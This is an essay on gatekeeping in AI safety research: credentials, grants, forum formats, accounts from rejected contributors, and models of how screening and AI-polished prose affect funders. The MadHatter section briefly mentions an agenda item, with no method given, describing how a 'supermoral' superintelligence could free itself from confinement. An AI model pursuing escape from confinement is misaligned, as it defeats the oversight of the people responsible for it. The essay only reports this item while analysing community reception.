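# Gatekeeping in AI safety research: credentials, grants and formats in how the field judges work

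## How AI safety work is funded, published and noticed

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a definition of AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Alignment, its best-known branch, aims to make AI systems match the behaviour, goals and values that people intend. This definition closely follows the wording in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

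More people want to work in AI safety than the field has money, jobs or readers for, so somebody has to choose among them. Gatekeeping is control of that choice by a few people or institutions, whether or not they choose fairly. Most research fields have gatekeepers. AI safety is unusual because outsiders once dismissed it for its founders' lack of credentials (formal marks of competence such as a degree, an affiliation or a publication record), and critics now accuse it of demanding credentials from everyone else.

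### Origins outside the universities

Much of the field traces back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who, according to TIME, attended neither high school nor college. The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000, when he started it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Burden recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) that the institute at first planned to build a safe superhuman AI itself, and only later turned to the dangers such a system would pose. Yudkowsky developed his ideas largely in online essays, and LessWrong, the forum that grew up around them, became one of the field's first meeting places.

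People raised Yudkowsky's lack of a PhD often enough that he wrote about it in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008). He argued that it was seldom the real reason they rejected his claims. In his account, they heard something that sounded like science fiction or a doomsday cult, rejected it on the spot, and then looked for a respectable reason. He thought earning the degree would therefore change little, because the same people would next ask for tenure. His example was Eric Drexler, who spent six years writing up the technical details of his vision of nanotechnology and earned a PhD for it but, as far as Yudkowsky had heard, didn't win over the people who had told him to get one. This is a single case, told by someone with a stake in the matter. A reply under the essay objected that a doctorate, or a good review from people who hold one, can count as some evidence without settling the question.

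Four years later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute. Much of the post is about substance, such as his view that the institute had ignored the possibility of AI that works as a tool, like Google Maps, and pursues no goals of its own. But he also criticized the institute for a "lack of impressive endorsements", a low output of publications, and staff without qualifications or achievements that suited them to the task. He did not ask for PhDs in particular; a successful business or a prestigious award would also have counted. He wanted legible evidence, meaning visible signs that an outsider can assess without checking the substance of the work. According to the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became the most-upvoted article LessWrong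 had ever had, and Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which became the field's most prominent funder.

AI safety gained academic respectability through a few people with university posts. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden thinks the publicity may have helped attract the money and researchers that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. Even so, most academics kept dismissing alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to the AI professor David Krueger, quoted in the Transformer magazine feature *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

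AI safety research was slow to gain commercial standing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early participant on LessWrong, and by 2018 he had set up a technical safety team at the company. A former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher recalls in *What just happened?*, a critical history of those years, that the team had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without the usual background in machine learning. Alignment became a skill that companies pay for after alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) to large language models, and the technique went into ChatGPT.

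*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

### Where researchers get their standing now

A newcomer today can seek credibility in many places. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer salaries, computing power and access to the most capable models. They also control what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which tests the most capable models, offer jobs with more freedom and have no product to sell. Universities offer degrees, supervision and intellectual independence, but the average doctoral stipend in computer science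 is roughly a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff.

Outside the companies, much of the money comes from philanthropists, since US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research. The most prominent funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which offers grants to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Like many of the field's donors, it has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. Training programmes offer a mentor and a first credential. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with established ones, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

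Researchers who want readers publish outside conferences. LessWrong offers a large audience and quick, detailed comments, while the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, offers a narrower audience to authors whom existing members trust. arXiv, a public server for preprints (papers released before, or without, formal peer review), provides a citable copy within days. Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML offer certification, because expert reviewers have read the paper and accepted it. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. Most people at a conference have usually seen a big paper on social media before it appears there.

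A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds MATS, the similar programme ARENA, and many of the nonprofits where graduates of both might look for work. One early judgement can therefore affect many later ones, which makes screening very important. Screening is the quick first look that decides which submissions get a full reading.

### Credentials, funding and format

Critics often treat a researcher's credentials, funders' decisions and the format of the work as a single kind of gatekeeping, but the three are distinct. Funding is separate from credentials because a funder can back someone with no credentials or turn down a professor. Format includes the work's length, vocabulary and citations, and whether it looks like a conference paper, a LessWrong post or neither.

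MIRI won a grant from Open Philanthropy, its largest critic-turned-funder, despite its lack of academic standing and the reservations of academics who reviewed its work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI was "not a part of mainstream academia" and that few people clearly had the background to judge its research. So it commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and asked its own technical advisers as well. With one notable exception, the reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers likened the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the research was going well, because they had no time for the long discussion it required. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway, partly because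 it doubted its own assessment.

The way MIRI presented its work also caused problems. One of the five results under review concerned logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. Outside reviewers did not assess it in 2016 because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Open Philanthropy also complained of MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication style, which it believed had put mainstream AI researchers off the whole subject.

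The following year, a researcher with an outstanding reputation in mainstream machine learning wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy then raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, citing the review as the first of its two main reasons. The reviewer's credentials influenced the decision, as MIRI had acquired none itself. The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the area, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement.

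### Two opposed complaints

The strongest version of the outsiders' complaint is that nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI, so nobody knows which training best prepares a person to find out. The few people able to judge new ideas are short of time, so they screen by signals they can check quickly, such as a degree, a known mentor, an earlier grant or the right vocabulary. Lay contributors, people who offer work without training, a job or a record in the field, fail that screen however good their ideas are. Some of these refusals must therefore be false rejections, meaning that a full assessment would have found the work valuable. Hardly anyone rereads rejected work, so nobody learns how many false rejections there are. The critics can also point to Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had almost none of the signals that screeners now look for.

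If critics are right that gatekeeping distorts how the field judges work, reviewers who see a famous name on a paper should rate it higher than reviewers who don't. Contests that hide names or accept entries from anyone should find good work that the usual channels missed, and some rejected work should later turn out to be valuable. A high rejection rate would show little on its own, because a field that receives many poor submissions will reject most of them even if it judges perfectly.

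Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes the academics' complaint that researchers who share donors, offices and friends, and who expect AI to transform the world soon, have built their own publishing system. In that system, insiders' posts and preprints carry weight, and experts from neighbouring fields seldom get to test claims before they spread. Mistakes that a sceptical outsider would catch survive, and newcomers reinvent methods that academics already have.

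Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that how people define a field affects whom the public and politicians treat as experts. They say AI safety has tended to treat work on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, although that work also aims to prevent harm from AI. In *What just happened?*, the former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher goes further and considers the term "AI safety" now mainly useful as the name of a social cluster.

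If this view is right, influential results would often circulate without outside review, and claims would become weaker when outsiders did examine them. A professor with no friends in the field would benefit little from being a professor.

The outsiders' and academics' complaints conflict most directly over a professor at a good university who has no contacts in the field. If the outsiders are right, the professor's credentials should be enough to win grants and attention, whereas the academics' complaint implies that this takes contacts. Evidence that grants and attention go to people with contacts cannot settle the question, since both sides expect it. MIRI's grants are ambiguous in the same way. A reviewer's academic reputation tipped the second decision, but Open Philanthropy had already counted it in MIRI's favour that they shared values, particularly on effective altruism.

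Both complaints could also be true. The field may have replaced university credentials with its own, such as a place at MATS or a high karma score, which LessWrong users earn from readers' votes. In that case, the field would exclude unknown amateurs and unknown professors alike.

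## Accounts from people who were turned away

Several people have written about having their AI safety work turned away, often on the forums where it happened. Some wanted readers, one wanted permission to post, and another wanted a job or a place on a training programme.

Accounts from people who were turned away can show that a certain kind of refusal happens and how it feels, but not how often the field loses good work. The sample is also skewed, because people who gave up quietly or never tried leave no account. One LessWrong commenter believed that most people had learnt to keep quiet about any solution they thought they had, unless they were already well known, like the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

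### Refused a reading

The writer who posts as funnyfranco, and signs essays "A. Nobody", wanted people to read a long argument that competition will end in human extinction. Companies and countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. funnyfranco argues that any developer who slows down to make a system safe loses to one who doesn't, so the race eliminates safety work. On this view, capitalism speeds up the process, but rival socialist states would produce the same result. Many people in AI safety say that competition makes alignment harder, but funnyfranco goes further and says it makes alignment impossible.

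Readers mostly ignored or downvoted this, and funnyfranco (2025) tried to explain why in *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*. The essay argues that AI safety tolerates pessimism only up to a point. Writers can say that alignment is hard, that little time is left, or even that humanity might not survive, but they lose their audience if they say it certainly won't. funnyfranco blames incentives, arguing that nobody gets a grant, a job or a publication for concluding that the problem has no solution, and that universities add another obstacle by demanding proof or data about systems that don't exist yet. The essay scored −5 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

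It is odd to call this conclusion forbidden, since one reader told funnyfranco that extinction by AGI, built because of capitalism, was a pretty mainstream position on LessWrong and probably Yudkowsky's own. funnyfranco doesn't quite hold the forbidden view either, because the same essay leaves some room for hope, calling the chances of survival slim, and near zero without fast action. The point about incentives is better, because a funder that pays for solutions will rarely pay someone to argue that there are none, whether or not that person is right.

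Apparently the same author complained in a farewell post on LessWrong that style, tone and fluency in the group's habits count for more there than logic. The author compared the situation to that of an amateur astronomer who spots an asteroid heading for Earth. The professionals ask who he is to have discovered it and never look where he is pointing.

The first critic to reply admitted only skimming the main essay, and rewrote the analogy. In the new version, the amateur walks into a conference on how to divert the asteroid and shows blurry photographs to people who have already tracked it with the largest telescopes. The critic called the essay's arguments entry-level but offered to assess the one the author thought most original. The author chose the claim that competition will eliminate alignment and asked who had made it before. The critic supplied earlier sources, including a 2011 text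 warning that an arms race might not permit caution. The author called this the best reply so far, but said the earlier writers had called competition "dangerous" without arguing that it made alignment "impossible".

The thread was about why nobody would give the argument a serious hearing, but other replies did seriously discuss the claim itself. One commenter objected that nobody wants an AI they can't control, so competition also pushes developers towards control. The first critic added that developers are racing towards suicide by mistake, and might stop if they understood that. The author answered that the incentives stay the same whatever one calls the race.

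A more sympathetic commenter admitted to not having read the essays properly either. The essays looked coherent and probably correct, but the commenter already agreed with them and saw that as a reason to skip them. The commenter thought the downvotes were unfair and guessed that voters had seen politics and reacted against it. The commenter, who had once spent a "ridiculous amount of time" on a huge post that almost everyone ignored, said a writer has to give people a reason to spend time reading. The author replied that only accepted members of the community can count on readers, and that a new member can't be an accepted one.

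Participants in the thread never agreed on whether credentials would have helped. One claimed that LessWrong users care about a PhD and ignore five years of private study. Another thought the typical user would trust a self-taught blogger over someone with a PhD, provided the blogger wrote persuasively. The author thought this second view only confirmed the complaint, because it meant that readers were swayed by persuasive writing when they should have been judging whether the claims were true.

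LessWrong users often argue with complaints they downvote. *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (soycarts, 2025) got a score of −4 and 26 comments, a few of them from habryka, who runs the site. Downvotes without comments seem to bother people more. An EA Forum user argued that AI is already unsafe because its training data carries a human history of domination, and reported getting downvotes within hours and no comments.

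Another writer had used a language model to organise a theory in the style of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The writer contacted several experts, got no reply, and guessed that they were "probably swamped by loads of nonsense that looks like mine". The writer's solution was to write a paper for peer review, where experts would have to make a good-faith attempt to evaluate it. Formal review may be the only place where someone without contacts is owed an answer, which supports the case made by the academics who want the field to use it more.

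### Should a smaller contribution come first?

The LessWrong user MadHatter had a doctorate and several patents, and readers still rejected the work. In November 2023 MadHatter published a run of posts on "ethicophysics", a theory of ethics modelled on the laws of physics. MadHatter (2023), in *My Alignment Research Agenda ("the Ethicophysics")*, divided the project into four parts:

- a complete scientific account of religion
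- a complete scientific account of politics and history
- a procedure by which a "supermoral" superintelligence could free itself from confinement without hurting anyone
- a description of the human brain detailed enough for someone to reverse-engineer it

MadHatter described the first three as theoretically complete. MadHatter kept the fourth private at the urging of Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who focuses on the brain's algorithms, because it might help people build more capable AI. The agenda also had instructions for building an aligned superintelligence, under which developers would build the alignment part first, test continuously as they add pieces, and leave the most dangerous capabilities until last. They would then switch the system on and see if it kills them. The post has a "Humor" tag, a score of −13 and no comments.

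MadHatter offered $1,000 for the most helpful explanation of the downvotes and $100 for each of the next three. Many people answered, complaining of five posts in five hours, a text that opened with a long list of exercises, and a series of links that ended at a login page. Several couldn't tell what the posts were for, and one had at first suspected a hoax. Another pointed out that MadHatter claimed to explain religion and history completely, expressed no doubt and cited no earlier work, so a reader couldn't tell which ideas were new. MadHatter paid all four bounties, called the advice to post less "very solid", and wrote the agenda partly in response.

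In another post, MadHatter predicted that LessWrong would dislike any real solution to alignment when it first appeared, because whoever posted it would have too little karma. One reader doubted this, since the site doesn't display an author's karma next to a post. MadHatter replied that the real issue was reputation, and that theirs was probably "total unknown". Another reader thought presentation mattered more because, in their experience, people who carefully explain where and why they depart from the consensus earn upvotes even from those who disagree. MadHatter accepted that as a reason to be "less trollish".

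The post had imagined LessWrong users reasoning that if someone were about to hit a baseball into outer space, they would already know his name. One reader called this the crux and agreed with the imagined users. The reader argued that a person capable of a major contribution to alignment could probably show their competence first by making a smaller, less controversial one. Even Einstein, the reader wrote, had earned a PhD and presented his results in a form that physicists accepted.

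MadHatter answered by listing a PhD in computer science, a publication in a theory journal, a patent from a senior research post at one AI company, and several more patents from another, where MadHatter had led the machine-learning team. The response was "Interesting, this is more competence-requiring stuff than I expected," but nobody seems to have gone back to the theory as a result.

MadHatter had credentials, so a lack of them can't explain the reception. Readers may not have known about the doctorate when they voted, but those who explained their downvotes asked for clarity, modesty and references to earlier work, and none asked for a degree. Some mentioned reputation. One warned that for every insightful post by an unfamiliar author, readers come across hundreds of poor ones, and that many give up early unless they already know of the author.

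Asking for a smaller contribution is more generous to outsiders than demanding credentials, because proving a small result or finding an error in a published one requires no university post. It also leaves the work to the author, who already knows the theory and can extract a checkable piece of it much faster than a stranger can.

Skill in one subject is only slight evidence of skill in another, though, and a dissertation on computer vision is weak evidence that ethicophysics works. The small contribution therefore has to be in alignment, or better still in the theory itself. One reader asked for the latter, in a single post of under 5,000 words that explained the idea from start to finish without claiming it was correct. MadHatter wrote a version for sceptics but posted it on Substack because LessWrong was limiting how often MadHatter could post.

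The Einstein example is weaker than it looks. The reader first wrote that the PhD came before the groundbreaking results, then corrected this to say they came at about the same time. A physicist who waited for the degree would therefore have noticed him no sooner. MadHatter made a different point with Einstein, that the physics establishment in Nazi Germany had derided his work as "Jewish" physics. This shows that an establishment can reject good work for bad reasons, but not that LessWrong did so here. MadHatter conceded in the same reply that poor writing might be part of the problem.

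MadHatter also predicted that the work would stay unpopular until it was endorsed by someone of high status, such as a user with as much karma as the researcher John Wentworth. The prediction fits both explanations. The work will stay unpopular without an endorsement if the theory is good but readers follow status, and also if the theory is bad, because then nobody of that standing will endorse it.

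### Refused a platform

Moderators asked another newcomer to make a smaller contribution first. This person had submitted a proposal to LessWrong, as a first post, for measuring AI alignment with life as the starting point. The author says the first feedback was that the text was too simple, and that after adding detail, they were told it was too complex and cut it back.

A moderator then said they would not read the proposal closely enough to judge it and didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The author took this to mean a simple post about something else would unlock the account, but had little interest in "producing something random" when the proposal was the whole reason for joining. After private messages and an email to the team, the author raised the matter in an open discussion thread, and LessWrong banned the account.

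The author posted the story on the EA Forum as an example of gatekeeping and of how little diversity of thought such communities allow. A reader who had skimmed the proposal said that its ideas were scattered and very hard to follow. The author, who had said they might be totally wrong and would like to know if so, welcomed this as honest feedback. They agreed that the paragraphs could be in a better order and that some of the background should go.

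This account of the ban comes only from the author, who may have left out some of the moderators' reasons. The moderator's refusal to read the proposal closely troubled the author more than the criticism did. A stranger's blunt paragraph on another site was more useful than the whole exchange with LessWrong, and it can't have taken long to write. But readers can choose when to offer that kind of help, while a moderator has to deal with every newcomer in the queue.

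### Refused a job or a training place

*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous essay from 2026, is by a professional designer of AI products who wanted to use AI to help animals. She entered a hackathon, won a place on a fellowship, built a product and gave talks about it before the rejections began. One organisation turned her down three times in nine months, while its material for funders described her product and linked to her website. Its leader later asked her to volunteer on one of its projects as a graphic designer, which isn't her profession.

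She also applied to a technical course in AI safety. The organisers advised her to take their course for people without a technical background first, then rejected her from that one two days later. Another programme turned her down, and when she asked for feedback, it gave none and asked when she could start. An AI safety organisation that was hiring a product designer sent her an automated rejection without an interview. Meanwhile, people with similar backgrounds who had started when she did were running and mentoring in the programmes that had rejected her as a student.

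She concludes that the field selects through referrals, so the same people become "first as fellows, then facilitators, then founders". She is most annoyed that effective altruism says it allocates by measured impact. She also complains that her work helped raise funds that paid for other people's teams, although she doesn't describe being refused a grant. Outside the movement, she won a place on a programme in responsible AI design and an award that now pays for her next project, and she has decided to stay outside.

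The programme that reversed its decision is good evidence of careless selection, since nothing about her application had changed. Her evidence about referrals is weaker, because she saw who advanced but not how the organisations chose them, and she never found out who got the design job. She doesn't name the organisations because she wants them to change and doesn't want to shame them. That is considerate, but it means nobody can ask them for their side.

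She suspects that referrals also favour men, because people tend to recommend others of their own gender. At the organisation with the design job, two of the 31 technical staff she counted were women, and at the one that used her product, two of 12 fellows were. She compares this with effective altruism as a whole, which one survey found to be 71% male. If 29% of the people available were women and selection was random, a group of 12 would include two or fewer women more than a quarter of the time, so the fellowship's figure is weak evidence. A group of 31 would do so only about once in 450 times. But the right comparison is with people who have the technical skills for those jobs, and women may well make up less than 29% of them. The gap could come from referrals or from the pool of applicants.

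Her case counts against the idea that a smaller contribution is enough. She didn't get a place, even though she had a finished product that a stranger could look at in minutes and an organisation in the field valued it enough to show it to funders.

### Outsiders who found readers

Some people without the usual credentials have had their informal work taken seriously. The clearest example is the pseudonymous writer Janus, whose long forum post *Simulators* appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Earlier theorists had spent years debating which type of AI would be safest, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions. Janus argued that language models fit none of these types. A model trained to predict text learns to continue a passage as its writer would have, so it can play any number of characters. Janus called this kind of system a simulator.

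*Janus' Simulators*, an article on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the idea to a general audience, and academic researchers later used it to analyse the alignment problem. In *ricraz's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who posts as ricraz, wrote that Janus could "reasonably be described as the Jane Goodall of AI", and thought the work had a real chance of leading to new paradigms. Janus is a pseudonym that conceals any degree the writer may have, so few of these readers can have been responding to one.

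John Wentworth, whose karma MadHatter used as a measure of high status, is a second example. He made his name as an independent researcher, outside any university, company or established nonprofit. *The Plan*, his overview of his research priorities, is about as informal as MadHatter's agenda. Its first two steps are to resolve basic confusions about what an agent is and to build an AI that learns human values. The third is an ellipsis and the fourth is "profit!" Wentworth gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time. People took his ideas seriously despite the jokes and confidence. One survey of promising alignment research listed his hypothesis that neural networks learn much the same abstractions as humans, which would make alignment far easier if true.

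Wentworth is a weaker example than Janus, because his independence shows that he had no institution behind him but not what education he had. Many apparent outsiders trained in another field, as Byrnes did in physics.

Readers' complaints about MadHatter suggest one reason Janus fared better. *Simulators* began with categories that people in AI safety already used and showed where language models didn't fit them, so a reader could see at once what was new. Contacts may also have helped. The survey that listed Wentworth's hypothesis credited the work on simulators to people from EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, so other researchers were already associated with Janus's ideas when most readers met them.

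## Arguments for and against judging work by credentials and format

Some of the readers who dismissed outsiders' work admitted that they hadn't read it properly, as did one who sympathised. Defenders of screening think such readers usually decide correctly, because the people best able to judge new ideas have time to consider only a small share of them.

Funders describe the same shortage. In May 2026 a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that money was held up because very few people could vet projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The organisation had closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could spend more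 time planning new projects and recruiting founders for them.

### What a screen saves and what it loses

Evaluators screen submissions to save time. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 submissions, of which 5 are valuable, and an expert needs two hours to read each submission properly. The expert would find all five by reading everything, but this would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

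Now suppose the funder first checks each submission briefly for signs of competence, such as a relevant degree, a clear summary and references to earlier work. This screen passes 4 of the 5 valuable submissions and 5% of the other 995, which is about 50. The expert then reads about 54 submissions in about 108 hours. Roughly one in 13 of them is valuable, compared with one in 200 in the original pile. Screening all 1,000 submissions at three minutes each adds only 50 hours.

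The funder loses one good idea. To recover it, the expert would have to read the other 946 submissions, which would take almost 1,900 hours. In that time the expert could read the submissions that pass the screen in 17 more rounds like this one and find 68 good ideas. If good ideas are all worth about the same, the funder should accept the loss.

The case for screening by credentials and format is weaker if one idea may be worth more than all the others combined, and if that idea is more likely than the others to be screened out. Critics of gatekeeping believe both things about alignment. Because nobody has solved the problem, they expect the solution to look strange to people who have been working on it. Their belief that the best idea is more likely to be screened out is the harder one to support, because most worthless submissions also look strange.

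### When good prose becomes cheap

A screen works only if good submissions pass it more often than bad ones. Economists call a sign of quality a costly signal when it takes effort to produce and capable people can produce it more easily than others. A clear, well-referenced paper used to be a costly signal. Someone who understood the subject could write one in a few weeks, while someone who didn't would need much longer or give up, so readers learnt something about the author before checking the paper's claims.

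Language models now let anyone produce that signal with little effort. In the invented example, suppose polished prose now gets 40% of the weak submissions through, up from 5%. The expert then has to read about 402 submissions, which takes 804 hours. Only the same four, about 1%, are valuable, so finding each one takes about 200 hours, up from 27.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints and used a detector to flag abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference among those not flagged, but less likely among those flagged. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

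The study doesn't prove that AI caused the change. The detector almost certainly misses authors who edit heavily, and the study measures quality by reviewers' opinions. The data end in June 2024, and the researchers expected better models to have much larger effects.

Kusumegi and colleagues warned that editors and reviewers might respond by relying more on an author's pedigree and institution. They didn't test this, but a job market provides some evidence. In April 2023, the website Freelancer.com gave some members a tool that wrote a cover letter tailored to any advertised job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined more than 5 million applications from before and after the launch. Before it, employers were more likely to contact workers whose letters closely matched the job. Afterward, that correlation fell by 52%, while the correlation between being contacted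 and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22%.

The letters lost value even when workers hadn't used the button. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT, but anyone who still wrote a careful letter presumably suffered too. Cui and colleagues suggested that the shift towards reputation could favour established workers over newcomers.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, though those totals wouldn't show whether employers were hiring less able workers.

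A funder with 402 submissions to read has the same reason to rely on reputation. Suppose it adds a second test, such as a known mentor or an earlier grant, which passes three of the four remaining good submissions and one in eight of the 398 weak ones. This returns the workload almost exactly to its original level, but the funder loses a second good submission.

| Invented example | Submissions read in full | Hours | Good ideas found | Share of readings that find one |
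|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Screen on credentials and format | 54 | 108 | 4 | 7% |
| Same screen, after AI polish | 402 | 804 | 4 | 1% |
| Same screen plus a reputation test | 53 | 106 | 3 | 6% |

That second lost idea comes from someone without a reputation. An unknown person can learn to write a good paper alone, but needs other people's help to get a mentor or a grant. Making polished writing easy to produce therefore does most harm to unknown people who could already write well.

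### When another funder has already refused

Grantmakers also worry about adverse selection, where the people who apply are worse on average than the group they come from, for reasons the grantmaker can't see. For example, a person who applies to a second funder has often been turned down by the first.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 projects are good, and the first funder backs 16 of the good ones and 8 of the 80 poor ones. The second funder then chooses from the remaining 76, of which only 4, or about 5%, are good. If it judges as accurately as the first, it will back about three of the four good projects and seven of the 72 poor ones. About three in ten of its grants will go to good projects, compared with about two thirds of the first funder's.

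The first funder may also know things that aren't in the application, such as a credible report of plagiarism or an earlier grant that produced nothing, and it often can't publish them. A new funder is therefore sensible to ask who has already turned the applicant down.

But a project can lack money even if no one has judged it to be bad. Under the Coefficient Giving post, a commenter asked why several well-regarded organisations still had room for millions of dollars if money was available. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that even a group the funder rates highly may be looking for other donors, may fall just below the funder's bar, or may be waiting for staff with time to assess it. The grantmaker also had private information that counted against some of another funder's grantees. A second funder can't tell these cases apart, and if it treats every funding gap as a refusal, it will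 mark down projects that are only waiting to be assessed.

Evaluators who copy one another make this much worse. In the example, a project that one funder has refused has about a 5% chance of being good. If a second funder examines it independently and also refuses, the chance falls to about 1%. If the second funder copies the first, the chance stays at about 5%, but a third funder who mistakes the two refusals for independent judgements will put it at about 1%. Each further copy makes the applicant look worse without adding any evidence. Copying can also inflate the reputation of someone whose first grant was lucky.

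Funders could avoid much of this by telling each other why they refused funding, as another commenter suggested to Coefficient Giving. A refusal because the funder had no time should affect the next funder's decision very differently from a refusal because the funder found invented data.

### How weak work can hide good work

Weak submissions take time to read, and the independent researcher John Wentworth thinks they can also damage a whole field. He made this argument in 2023, in comments under his post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, to explain why he would rather alignment research had no money than government money.

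Wentworth argued that a little bad research does no harm, but a great deal of it stops good researchers from finding each other. He compared this to a story in which a farmer ties a ribbon round the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried, then returns with a shovel to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest. When bad research is widespread, newcomers learn to do it too, and outsiders can no longer trust a randomly chosen expert. He expected that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, useless projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field. Cancer research can survive a lot of bad work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, but alignment has no comparable test.

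One commenter asked whether he had evidence beyond an "anecdotal leprechaun" and credited France's success in mathematics to its many secure, publicly funded posts. Another pointed out that machine learning is a huge field that gets a lot of public money and still makes progress, perhaps because experiments show what works and the top conferences reject about three quarters of papers.

Mathematics and machine learning are good counterexamples to the idea that size alone ruins a field. However, both fields have ways of finding valuable work, because mathematicians can check a proof and machine-learning researchers can run a program. Wentworth's argument applies best to the parts of alignment where researchers can do neither. He thought those were also the dangerous parts, since people can usually deal with a problem they foresee.

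In *The median researcher problem*, a 2024 post, Wentworth claimed that the ideas that spread through a field are mostly the ones its average researchers like, even when the best researchers know better. His example was a field where most people misunderstand statistics, so badly analysed studies do well. His argument supports keeping weak work out, but it gives little support to using credentials to do so, because if he is right, a publication record in such a field mainly shows that average researchers approved of someone's work.

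Wentworth also suggested that a small, unusually competent community could outperform a whole field. One commenter distrusted any theory in which the author's own group turned out to be cleverer than everyone else, and noted that academia is harder to enter than a blogging site. The objection is fair, because a community can also misjudge its own competence, and its way of selecting work then has the same fault as the wider field's.

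### Problems that are hard to explain

Screens affect what people choose to work on as well as whose work gets read. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so would probably hold back an AI system until it was solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may release the system without noticing that the problem remains. Dai expects researchers and funders to have trouble with illegible problems too, and so to neglect them.

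Dai's examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the human tendency to overlook risks while trying to do good, and the danger of relying on AI for safety research if it can't reason well about philosophy. A researcher would probably have little to show a funder after six months on either. A newcomer who needs a second grant is better off choosing a problem where six months' work produces something to show, such as a graph. In the 2023 comments, Wentworth similarly warned that if everyone works where feedback is good, the field will ignore the most dangerous problems.

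Dai also concludes that solving legible problems may do harm by bringing forward the release of powerful AI while the illegible problems remain. A commenter doubted that leaders hold systems back over problems they can see, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". This objection weakens Dai's conclusion about legible work but does not affect the point about funding, because funders can neglect obscure problems whether or not companies pay attention to the obvious ones.

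The same commenter suspected that researchers had neglected many obscure problems for good reason, and worried that the post would draw scarce talent into "fruitless navel-gazing". This objection is harder to answer. AI alignment was once an obscure concern that respectable researchers dismissed, which shows that a field can wrongly neglect a problem. But people picked this example after it succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the obscure problems that were rightly neglected, so a funder can't tell from one success how often to back an obscure problem.

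Evaluators can also cite Dai's argument in their defence. Dai thinks making an obscure problem clear is almost as good as solving it. If that is true, an evaluator who asks for a clearer explanation is asking for some of the most valuable work the author could do. Asking for clarity is different from requiring a conference template or the right vocabulary, although an author whose work has just been screened out may see all three as demands about format.

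### Hero licences

*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is the best-known attack on judging people by their standing. It is an imaginary conversation set in 2010 between a younger Yudkowsky, who is writing Harry Potter fan fiction, and a critic called Pat Modesto. A masked stranger from 2014 says the story will have more reviews than any of the 500,000 others on its website. The younger Yudkowsky gives success on that scale a 10% chance.

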